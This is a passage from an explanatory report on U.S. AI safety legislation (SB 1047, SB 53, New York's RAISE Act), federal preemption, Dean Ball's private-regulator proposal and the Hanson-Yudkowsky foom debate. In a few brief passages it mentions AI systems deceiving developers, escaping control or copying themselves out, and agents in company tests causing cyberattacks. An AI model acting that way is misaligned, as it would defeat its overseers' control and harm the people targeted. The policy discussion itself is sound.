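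The amendments may not have been his doing, since Anthropic had asked for many of the August changes and open-source developers had pressed for others. Kohler (2024) reports in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that Wiener cited the $10 million threshold for adapted models as a response to the developers' concerns. Votes against the bill in the Senate rose from one in May to nine in August, but by then the newsletters were a small part of the campaign against it. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several industry associations opposed the bill. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, and a16z had each sent a letter backed by hundreds of companies. Fei-Fei Li, a well-known AI researcher at Stanford, warned that the bill would harm open models and academic research. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, also opposed it. Lofgren, like Ball,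 argued that the science of AI safety was not ready to support such requirements.

So many people made the same arguments to Newsom that nobody can tell from his veto which of them he listened to. His veto message named no newsletter, company or donor. The writers may have given lobbyists better arguments, or Newsom may have vetoed the bill for political reasons and chosen his arguments afterward. A historian would need records of his meetings or an account from his staff to tell which happened.

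The bill's supporters were sure that Newsom had vetoed it for political reasons. Alexander, citing anonymous people from their campaign, wrote that opponents had publicized a poll with loaded questions. After people from both sides agreed on fairer wording, Californians favored the bill by 62 percent to 25. He blamed the veto on rich Silicon Valley opponents with ties to the governor, above all the investor Ron Conway. By his account, Conway had organized technology companies against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom, had given $200,000 to fight it, and had apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Alexander thought safety advocates had not been in politics long enough to earn such favors. His account fits the odd reasons in the veto message, but his evidence was circumstantial, and he admitted that he did not fully understand why Conway opposed the bill.

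The fight also deepened the division between the two camps. On Lawfare's podcast in October, the law professor Kevin Frazier told Ball that SB 1047 had become a "litmus test" for belonging to the AI safety community. Some supporters talked of allying with unions and campaigners against misinformation to pass a much broader law. Ball asked them not to, and suggested breaking the bill into smaller pieces that both camps might accept. In 2025, Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53.

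## How did they respond to the state AI bills of 2025?

Newsom signed SB 53, an AI safety law, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Newsom called the new law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June. Dean Ball, the leading newsletter critic of SB 1047, liked much of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. By then he was more worried about the other AI bills in state legislatures and whether Congress would override them.

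### What the two laws require

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Its full requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it tests models for catastrophic risks, reduces those risks, and protects unreleased models from theft. The company must then follow that framework. Whenever it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and outside testers' role in them. Smaller companies that have trained an equally large model publish a much shorter report.

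A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escapes control. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If lives are in immediate danger, they must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. No official approves the framework or the model.

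Wiener left most of what had made SB 1047 controversial out of SB 53. The new bill has no ban on releasing dangerous models, no shutdown requirement, no yearly audits, no checks on customers who rent computing power and no regulatory board. It keeps the whistleblower protections. The largest penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the bill's revenue threshold and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

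Legislators also weakened the bill during 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists changes they made to satisfy opponents. They removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. Transformer observed in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* that without audits, catching a company that broke its promises would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up.

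New York's bill changed more. The version that passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), still banned the release of dangerous models. The final version is the New York State Legislature's *RAISE Act*.

| | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, final version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
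| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Incident reports go to | Attorney general and homeland security officials | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |

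Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Companies had also fought it. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reported that a group backed by the venture capital firm a16z had spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in the state that year. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

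The final RAISE Act still goes further than SB 53 in some ways. The new office can write rules, and large developers pay its costs. They must also file a statement naming their main owners before operating a frontier model in New York. This is registration rather than a license, because the office does not judge whether the model is safe.

### Did Ball endorse SB 53?

In late August 2025, Ball told Transformer that he was about 75 percent confident Newsom would sign SB 53 by the end of September. Newsom signed it on September 29. Ball's forecast was not an endorsement, and he gave his own view in *What's up with the States*, published in Hyperdimensional on August 21.

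He praised both bills for three reasons. They matched policies he had already advocated, including thresholds based on company size, which spare start-ups. They let developers choose their own safety methods and held them only to what they had promised. They also gave America a lighter alternative to the European Union's code of practice for AI models, and America could encourage other governments to adopt it. He called the dangers the bills addressed "believable enough" and thought the drafters' restraint deserved applause, whether or not readers agreed with the substance.

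His objections were milder than in 2024, and the September amendments dealt with two of them. He had feared that audits would turn into box-checking, and legislators dropped the audits. He had also thought developers would have to report too many harmless cases of models deceiving them, and suggested counting only deception that posed "a material risk". Under the amended bill, deception counts only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The wording is close, but other critics were also asking for changes, so the amendment may not have been a response to him.

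Ball also worried that later legislatures could easily turn a duty to publish a safety plan into a duty to adopt particular safety measures. That objection still stands, and New York's decision to give an agency rule-making power makes such a change more plausible, though the agency has yet to show how it will use that power. He couldn't see whom the laws would help, and doubted that ordinary Americans would trust AI companies more because of mandatory disclosures about biological risk, but he told Transformer "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

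This qualified approval fell short of an endorsement, since he never urged Newsom to sign the bill. Three days after Newsom signed it, Ball came closer to endorsing it in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, which proposed a federal disclosure rule that built on California's. He now thought there was enough real-world evidence that frontier models could significantly help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology, and he thought the risk justified "modest policy action". He had demanded this kind of evidence when he opposed SB 1047.

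### Who still opposed both laws?

Logan Kolas opposed both bills. In *NY's AI laws won't work. We need a national framework*, he argued that questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons should be left to Congress. Two industry groups, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, also opposed SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic supported SB 53.

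But opponents of regulation no longer agreed with one another. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, approved of SB 53 because the law left room for experiments while giving the state information about new risks. Kolas had a reasonable point about which level of government should handle weapons, but Congress had not passed a law on this, and a state requirement to publish a safety plan doesn't stop it from passing one later. Both states also let officials accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own if it is at least as strict.

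A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI replied more broadly to Ball and two other critics of state bills, Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein. It accepted many of their criticisms of RAISE and SB 1047 but denied that these justified opposing the bills, arguing that both were far better than the average AI bill even by the critics' own standards. Ball's August post partly supports this, since he was much more alarmed by laws in Illinois and Nevada that restrict AI in mental health care. He read them as requiring a chatbot to refuse a user who felt lonely and asked for help cheering up.

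### How many state bills were there?

Supporters of federal preemption often cited more than 1,000 state AI bills. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, put the number at 1,200 and said that fifty states were going in fifty directions. The total is roughly right, but it includes bills that set up study committees or punish people for spreading malicious deepfakes. Ball used the figure in August 2025, then explained that only "several dozen" of the bills would substantially regulate AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had reached a similar conclusion that summer in *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*.

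Later counts support them. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* cites a tracker that found 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025. States enacted 136 of them, but only 26 of the new laws, about 2 percent of the bills introduced, directly regulated AI companies. Other trackers define an AI bill differently. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 219 that became law, 62 percent of them in states Trump had won. PYMNTS reported that about 450 of the year's bills targeted private companies and individuals. That is many more than Ball's several dozen, though a bill can apply to a private company without changing much.

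The number of new laws also understates the work for companies, since they have to track serious bills that eventually fail. And one law in California can matter more than twenty elsewhere, because so many developers and customers are there.

In early 2025, Ball most feared the state bills against algorithmic discrimination, which happens when software used for decisions such as hiring or lending treats people unfairly because of their race, sex or another protected trait. Colorado had passed a broad law against it in 2024. Legislators in nearly 20 states, including Texas, had since introduced bills on the same model, and Ball thought Colorado's approach might become the national standard. The bills failed almost everywhere. Colorado had so much trouble implementing its own law that its Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported a federal ban on state AI laws.

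In January 2026 Ball thought the danger had returned in another form. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) that there were now too many substantial bills for him to cover most of them. A Tennessee bill would have made it a serious felony to train a model that could form an emotional relationship with a user. A Missouri bill would have required a label on any image made or modified with AI, which might have included photographs taken with modern autofocus. Discrimination bills were back in Washington, New York and New Mexico.

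These were proposals, and strange bills often die in committee. By the summer, Engine, which represents start-ups, had counted more than 1,500 bills in 45 states in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). It found that states were moving from broad frameworks to narrower rules on subjects such as chatbots and children. It warned that a company with users in a dozen states could face a dozen sets of obligations. Ball was therefore right that rules were multiplying, but the states were not copying Colorado's broad law, which had worried him most.

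### Should Congress override the states?

Preemption appeals to AI optimists because a company usually trains one model for the whole country. If California requires a change to the model, people in Ohio get the changed model too, although they never voted for anyone who passed the law. Neil Chilson told Reason that a state policy is no longer an experiment once its effects reach other states. Will Rinehart told Reason that any comprehensive California law would probably become the national standard. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* made a constitutional version of this argument, warning that some state proposals would impose large costs on outsiders for unclear local benefits.

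The argument is weaker for laws about how people use AI inside a state. A rule on whether local schools may use AI to predict misconduct doesn't require a developer to build a different model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that universal preemption was probably unnecessary and that the case for federal rules was strongest for model development. Ball also wanted states to stay free to regulate how their own schools and therapists use AI.

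Republicans in Congress first tried to override the states without creating a federal standard. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* describes their proposal, a ten-year ban on enforcing state or local laws that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The House passed a version in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) called the vote a clear rejection.

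The AI researcher Andrew Ng was disappointed. In *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation*, he told his newsletter readers that a shifting patchwork of state laws would probably hamper innovation and bring smaller benefits. After the defeat, Adam Thierer instead used his testimony to a House subcommittee that September to urge Congress to write a national framework promptly (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, 2025).

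In 2024 Ball and Rozenshtein had called for federal preemption of all state AI regulation, but in 2025 Ball proposed a trade. His draft bill, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), would require large developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, and companies with widely used chatbots to publish how they intend their models to behave. In return, states could pass no new laws aimed at AI developers on pricing, discrimination, mental health or disclosure for three years. The bill's own disclosure rules would be permanent. Consumer protection, civil rights and other general laws would still apply to AI.

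Ball admitted that preemption works best when lawmakers already agree on the national rules, and that they did not agree on rules for AI. He still thought a three-year pause in state lawmaking would give them time to work them out. An opponent can answer that people harmed during the pause would have to rely on older laws, and that Congress might do nothing with the time. By January 2026 he was arguing that Congress could not override the new bills one by one and needed "broad-based preemption of some kind".

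Trump had meanwhile tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he ordered federal officials to challenge the laws they considered burdensome and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. Ball wished the effort luck but warned that a president can do only so much alone. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, Hochul signed RAISE eight days after the order. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found that 29 states had enacted AI laws that year by July. States without new laws had more broadband money at stake on average, $921 million against $742 million, but a California law that was expected to pass would reverse that comparison, so the averages give little sign that the threat worked.

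In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that combined a federal framework with preemption. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026), the draft would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. The ban would probably cover laws like SB 53 but leave out many of the pricing and discrimination bills that Ball wanted to stop. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but told ArcaMax that it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states.

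The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms makes a moratorium without federal rules even less likely than it was in 2025. Any law that replaces the states' rules will need both Democratic support and Trump's signature.

### Have the laws been costly or useless?

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so developers have been subject to it for less than a year. The early evidence does not support predictions of a heavy burden. Before the vote, Transformer pointed out that most of the companies already published safety policies and reports on their models, though inconsistently. The law lets them use those reports to comply.

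A second state law has not doubled developers' work either. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* found that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. A developer can write each document once and satisfy both states' incident-reporting deadlines by meeting New York's shorter one, though it must also pay New York's fees and file the ownership statement. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded in February that frontier AI laws were not yet imposing the substantial extra burden on developers that supporters of preemption had predicted. These findings don't cover chatbot rules, which differ much more between states.

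The opposite prediction, that the laws will achieve little, is harder to test. California's first public summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. Even then, the summaries may miss many warning signs. Under both laws, the theft of a model or a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. Developers would generally have to report a loss of control that hurt nobody only if the model had also used deception to get around their controls in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The published frameworks could still matter in court, because they give judges and juries a record of what each company promised and what its competitors considered reasonable.

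## Which safety measures do the optimists support?

Research funding is the lightest safety measure because it requires nothing of AI companies. Cowen's Emergent Ventures grants paid for some alignment work, and Pethokoukis suggested a federal "moonshot". Optimists who accept new rules mostly favor light-touch regulation, which relies on disclosure, standards or audits and lets developers release models without asking permission. Ball's proposal for competing private regulators is the most detailed version.

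### Disclosure and whistleblowers

Ball named the publication of safety plans as one of SB 1047's smart ideas in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), a discussion held days after the veto. He thought publication would make the bill's "reasonable care" standard less vague, because courts could compare one company's plan with its competitors'. In *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, June 2026), he repeated his call for a national disclosure law, now that Illinois had joined California and New York in requiring disclosure.

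Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason for disclosure. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat reducing uncertainty about AI as a major policy goal in its own right.

The European Union already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. But according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The article attributes this at least partly to legal uncertainty about which incidents companies must report.

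Employees may know about an incident that their company keeps quiet. Whistleblower laws stop companies from punishing staff who report dangers to officials, and Ball counts these laws among the measures that would help in almost any future. But he thought the protection in SB 1047 was too broad at first, and that Anthropic was reasonable to object that the bill covered even janitors. Winter and Bullock also want secure channels to government offices, so that employees can report a danger without publishing company secrets.

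### Testing and DNA screening

Outside tests put more pressure on a company than a plan it wrote itself. After Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed Washington, officials considered approving new models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Pethokoukis (2026) responded "Yikes" to that idea in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*. Personal Learnings' *Faster, Please!*, a digest of his newsletter, describes the report cards he proposes as disclosure combined with verification. Customers and insurers could avoid a model with bad grades, but its developer could still sell it.

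Voluntary government testing can become a requirement in practice. A Hoover Institution paper notes that Trump's June 2026 order on testing explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, but Ball thought the order had led to informal licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Leviathan Waking* (2026) opens with a parable about a drug company that believes a safety review is voluntary and skips it. Ball still wants national security agencies to test models for threats they understand better than private experts do, such as foreign hackers who try to break into AI companies.

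Ball wants DNA orders screened, along with better systems for detecting outbreaks. Laboratories buy custom DNA from specialized suppliers, and a screening rule would require those suppliers to compare each order with known dangerous sequences, check who the customer is and refuse suspicious requests. The rule would require nothing of AI companies, but it might prevent someone who had learned from an AI model how to build a virus from getting the material. This makes it directly relevant to Noah Smith's fear of engineered viruses. Screening would do less against a new design that resembles nothing on the list of known sequences, or against a laboratory that can make its own DNA.

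### Rules for companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers as companies. Most earlier proposals, including SB 1047, applied to models above a certain size or cost.

The cost of AI falls too fast for those thresholds to work. In his work on private governance, Ball estimated that a given ability costs about a tenth as much after a year. If so, a company that needed $100 million to train a model in 2026 could match it for $1 million in 2028. A rule based on ability would soon cover start-ups, while one based on cost would miss the cheaper model. Developers also change their models almost weekly, and future systems may learn continuously or differ between users.

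Ball would identify large developers by their research spending, which companies already measure carefully because they deduct it from their taxes. The deduction also gives them more reason to overstate their spending than to hide it. A regulator would then supervise each developer's practices, much as a bank examiner studies how a bank manages risk without approving every loan. Winter and Bullock would instead address outdated thresholds by letting officials update legal definitions faster than legislators can amend a statute. That requires an agency with the power to write rules, which Ball wants to avoid.

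Incidents in the summer of 2026 strengthened the case for company-level rules. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) pointed out that AI companies' badly designed experiments had led to cyberattacks on the AI platform Hugging Face and on government websites before the companies released the models involved. A law regulating only model releases would not have applied to these experiments. Ball's approach also covers unreleased models, so he largely agrees with MacCarthy and Beier about what to regulate. But MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the writing of safety protocols for AI research, while Ball would leave most of that work to private bodies.

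But a company-level rule leaves out a small team that adapts a powerful open-weight model, even though that team might be the one planning an attack.

### Ball's private regulators

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, described how private regulation would work:

1. A legislature creates a commission of officials and outside experts. The commission licenses private regulators that can show technical skill and independence from the AI industry.
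2. Each developer decides whether to join the system and, if so, which private regulator to use.
3. The private regulator publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
4. A developer that meets the standards receives a certificate. People harmed by a customer's misuse of its models can then no longer sue the developer for damages.
5. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private regulator withdraws the certificate.
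6. The commission audits the private regulators too, and can revoke the license of one that ignores violations.

The protection covers only misuse by customers. If a company's own model escaped from a test and defrauded people, those people could still sue. The victims of the summer's cyberattacks would therefore have kept the right to sue.

Ball compared AI to the telephone network, since nobody can sue a phone company for a swindler's calls. He also doubted that lawsuits would produce good safety standards, because judges and juries would write the rules from whichever cases reached them. He cited estimates that victims receive only about half of what courts award. But he argued that governments need to do more than punish the people who misuse AI. If AI agents committed 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to chase each one, and the developer would have little reason to prevent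 more.

Ball preferred private regulators because every profession that AI threatens would lobby a single government agency. Lawyers or doctors, for example, could press it to require human review of AI's work. Competing regulators could also try different methods, including continuous audits by AI systems. In 2025 Ball accepted that governments could hire experts, and noted that the British and American AI safety institutes had staffed themselves well. By June 2026 he was more pessimistic. Officials had fired a new head of the American institute's successor within days of hiring him, and its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the Mythos crisis.

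### Who would watch the private regulators?

Developers might all choose the most lenient regulator. Ball's main safeguard against this is that when a regulator loses its license, every developer it certified loses protection, even those that did nothing wrong. A careful company therefore has a reason to avoid a lax regulator. He also suggested making the regulators' staff sell their stock in AI companies, keeping people who had recently worked in the industry off the boards, and limiting the proportion of staff they make up.

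The main safeguard, revoking a regulator's license, works only if developers expect the commission to use it. Suppose a strict regulator costs a developer $30 million more a year than a lax one, and losing protection would expose the developer to $400 million in lawsuits. The strict regulator is cheaper only if the lax one raises the yearly chance of losing protection by more than 7.5 percentage points. But Ball meant the commission to reserve revocation for serious misconduct, and if most leading developers used the same regulator, officials might never dare to revoke its license.

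In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) compared private regulators to credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid those agencies to rate mortgage investments, and many investments with top ratings later failed. Ball expected philanthropists to fund some private regulators, which would reduce the conflict of interest. But he also wanted the regulators to compete on cost, which suggests that developers would pay fees.

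Stout, who shares much of Ball's distrust of broad regulation, also thought a system of private regulators would depend heavily on the state it was meant to replace, since the regulators would need licenses and the power to demand information. He preferred clear rules against particular kinds of misuse, and perhaps identity checks for customers who want the most dangerous capabilities. He also wanted defensive AI to spread widely, and feared a few licensed regulators would slow it down. His approach is simpler, but it does little to address harm a model causes inside the company that built it.

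The legal protection is harder to defend when the harm is very large. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Ball mocked the idea that it is enough to hold a terrorist liable for a pandemic: "sue Al-Qaeda." Under the full version of his proposal, victims of such an attack could do little besides sue the attacker unless the developer had been grossly negligent. In his paper, Ball offers a compromise that would limit full protection to incidents below a damage threshold, such as $500 million. Above that threshold, courts could presume that a certified developer had been careful but let victims prove otherwise, or the protection could end altogether.

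In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a more basic objection to private monitoring. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared METR's monitoring of his company to bank supervision, and Karpf answered that bank regulators matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The arrangement may expose bad practices, but METR cannot force Anthropic to change them.

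Ball's June 2026 version partly answers Karpf. The government could buy AI only from certified companies, and uncertified ones would struggle to find insurance or large corporate customers. Ball even accepted that governments could require the largest developers to hold certificates. That would no longer be light-touch regulation in the usual sense, because those companies would need permission to operate, though not to release each model.

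Ball also has a personal stake in the idea. He has ties to Fathom, an organization that promotes private verification, and his employer, OpenAI, supports the general approach. But he published the original proposal more than a year before joining OpenAI, and most objections to it concern incentives that would be the same no matter who designed it.

### What the 2026 proposals concede about catastrophe

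The Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball then worked, rejected a hands-off policy in April 2026 in *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch*. The paper acknowledges doubts about Anthropic's claim that Mythos could disable software used by power plants, banks and armed forces. But it notes that JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft all seemed to believe the threat was real, and that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called an urgent meeting of bank leaders. The paper concedes the danger of a cyber catastrophe based on evidence from institutions with no obvious reason to exaggerate.

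In *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough*, published in The New York Times on May 4, Ball and a co-author from the other party argued that AI posed "immediate risks to national security" and warned that the country had no strong plan to protect itself (Ball, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), dated the next day, starts from Ball's political philosophy. He calls himself a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy and sees the state as a "tragic necessity" without which civilization is impossible. He accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe but remains "skeptical of 'existential risk'" and opposes pauses and bans.

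Congressman Don Beyer asked Ball why in the comments on Hyperdimensional. Ball answered that alignment had progressed further than many researchers expected ten years earlier. He thought companies would keep their data from one another's AI systems, so no single system would know everything. He also thought intelligence was extremely useful for solving practical problems, but not infinitely so. His one exception was biology, where he found it plausible that AI could design a weapon capable of wiping out humanity.

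The summer's cyberattacks came after this exchange and weaken his first reason, although none of them came close to threatening human survival. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What if superintelligence is just weak* accepted his point about the limits of intelligence but doubted that it helped much, since an AI system does not need to solve an impossibly hard problem to deceive its developers or copy itself out of their control.

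The exception for biology is a large concession. If an AI-designed weapon could kill everyone, AI can pose an existential risk without ever pursuing goals of its own.

### Which dangers do the measures cover?

| Measure | Biological or cyber misuse | Loss of control | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment grants | Can help models refuse dangerous requests | Work on the cause | No effect |
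| Published safety plans | Show what a developer tests for | Help if they cover unreleased models | Slight help, by informing the public |
| Whistleblower protection | Can expose missing safeguards | Can expose trouble before release | Can expose abuses by a company's leaders |
| Government tests and report cards | Strong where officials have secret knowledge | Weak if a model behaves well only in tests | Can make it worse if officials choose who gets access |
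| Screening of DNA orders | Blocks one step toward a virus, does nothing about cyberattacks | Blocks one way an AI system could kill many people | No effect |
| Independent audits | Check that safeguards exist and work | Can cover unreleased models and AI that builds better AI | Some help, if auditors examine leaders' decisions |
| Rules for large developers | Miss small teams using open-weight models | Cover unreleased models | Spare small competitors but don't limit large companies |

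The measures do least about concentration of power, although Ball takes that danger seriously. *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, a summary of his 80,000 Hours interview, reports his worry about AI companies with market values of $50 trillion. He said he could imagine a few wealthy people living off their control of bottlenecks in the economy while AI does most of the valuable work. He proposed no rules because nobody yet understands the problem well and early regulation is hard to undo.

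He would protect against it mainly by giving many people access to powerful AI. In June 2026 he wrote that bad outcomes are much more likely if only a narrow group can use frontier models, since that group would probably already be powerful. But wider access also gives more people the chance to misuse a model, so limiting release to reduce misuse increases the danger from a narrow group.

### Can disclosure stop a dangerous release?

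Safety advocates object to laws like SB 53 mainly because a company can publish an excellent plan, report honestly that its new model is dangerous, and release the model anyway. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, pressed for a much stricter rule when he debated Ball on Shapira's podcast. *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?* describes his position that AI companies should have to meet safety standards before they serve the public, as drug makers, aircraft makers and restaurants already must. He would let nobody develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that people could control it and the public strongly supported building it.

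Ball answers that nobody yet knows how to write such a standard. He thinks AI companies have the best first drafts and can improve them only by watching how large numbers of people use their models. An official who must approve a model without a clear standard will refuse, because nobody can show that the model is safe enough. Ball accepted the criticism that auditors would at first only check companies against their own plans, but he expected them to learn enough within a few years to agree on better plans.

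*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) shows that the same problem exists inside companies. Lorica has a low p(doom) and usually prefers to apply existing laws. He found it more practical to require companies to test an internal model before using it to build its successor than to ban self-improving AI, which nobody has clearly defined. But he asked who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model had passed.

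Ball's answer is convincing for dangers that first appear as small failures, such as a chatbot that helps with minor hacking. It is much weaker for the biological weapons that he considers a plausible threat to humanity, because the first failure after release could be a pandemic. For that danger he relies partly on DNA screening and outbreak detection, which can work even if the attacker used a model that no law covers.

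## Why did debates with rationalist writers settle so little?

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky held the first long debate about AI between an economist and a rationalist writer, on the blog they then shared. Many of its arguments came back in later exchanges between AI optimists and safety advocates, and few participants ever adopted the other side's view. In 2023, researchers arranged a more careful debate to find out why.

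### One AI or many?

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether an AI system that could improve itself might suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, which they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects their posts and the transcript of a live follow-up debate in 2011.

Yudkowsky's argument began with an AI system good enough at programming to improve itself. The improved version would be a better programmer, so it would find further improvements. He compared this to a nuclear pile. If the first improvement is worth one unit and each unit leads to 0.9 more, the total never passes 10. If each unit leads to 1.1 more, the fiftieth round alone adds over 100. A small team might therefore cross the threshold of one without realizing it, and its AI might overtake everyone else within weeks or even hours.

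Hanson thought intelligence consisted mostly of accumulated knowledge and many specialized tools, which no small team could produce alone. He expected developers to copy and buy one another's improvements, so the whole economy would speed up together. He also expected the first machines with human-level abilities to be emulations, software copies of scanned human brains.

| Question | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Hanson, 2008 | By December 2026 |
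|---|---|---|---|
| What makes AI capable? | A few insights into how intelligence works | Knowledge and tools that many people build up | Fairly simple learning methods with vast amounts of data and computing power |
| General or specialized? | General | Specialized for a long time | General |
| Which comes first? | AI | Brain emulations | AI |
| Who leads? | One project can leave all the others behind | Many developers with similar abilities | Several companies, close together |
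| How fast is the change? | Weeks or less after the threshold | As fast as the whole economy can change | Large gains every year, but no takeover |

Hanson's predictions were better on competition and speed, and Yudkowsky's were better on what kind of machine would arrive. Neither expected developers to make so much progress by making similar models larger. Years later, in a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that Hanson's arguments against AI scaling quickly had failed, because adding thousands of chips had worked. But he admitted that he had not foreseen them failing in this way, and he took it as a lesson that the future is hard to predict.

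The success of larger models also bears on an argument about evolution that Yudkowsky made in 2013. He reasoned that if an apelike ancestor's brain only had to become four times larger to produce human intelligence, evolution would have done it sooner, so better algorithms probably made most of the difference. Critics replied that big brains need more food than most primates can find, and that humans owe much of their success to passing on knowledge. Language models became much more capable as they grew, without a new algorithm each time, which is modest evidence against Yudkowsky's reading. Their success doesn't fully support Hanson's reading either, because nobody had to write their knowledge in by hand.

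The main prediction is still unresolved. Yudkowsky expected the sudden jump to come after AI became good at AI research, and AI systems have only recently begun to write the code for their successors. We can therefore infer little about what happens next from the slow progress of earlier years.

In 2023, shortly after GPT-4 was released, Hanson restated his case. He started from the history of economic growth, which sped up when people took up farming and again when they built factories. Each change involved a whole society, and he expected the next one to do so too. One critic asked how anyone could know when such a trend applies. The critic argued that people would study the physics of the explosion to decide whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth, and that the speed of past economic transitions would be irrelevant.

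Hanson answered that his critics offered no other basis for estimating how fast AI would improve and were only appealing to uncertainty. He also thought they were assuming their conclusion. A superintelligent AI might well deceive its owners, he argued, but the owners would first have to overlook its growth to that level. His critics replied that developers often don't know what a new model can do, and that dangerous flaws in ordinary software have gone unnoticed for years. The cyberattacks that began in AI companies' own tests in the summer of 2026 support the critics on that point, though the agents were nowhere near outgrowing the world.

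### A bet on the end of the world

In January 2017 Bryan Caplan, another George Mason economist, bet Yudkowsky that unaligned AI would not end the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan paid $100 up front, and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if Caplan wins. They agreed that the world has not ended as long as biological humans are living on the surface of the Earth.

An ordinary bet on doom is pointless because whoever bet on it could not collect after winning. Caplan solved this by paying Yudkowsky first, so that Yudkowsky could spend the money before any catastrophe. The bet then works like a loan that Yudkowsky repays only if the world survives. Repaying double after 13 years amounts to real interest of about 5.5 percent a year.

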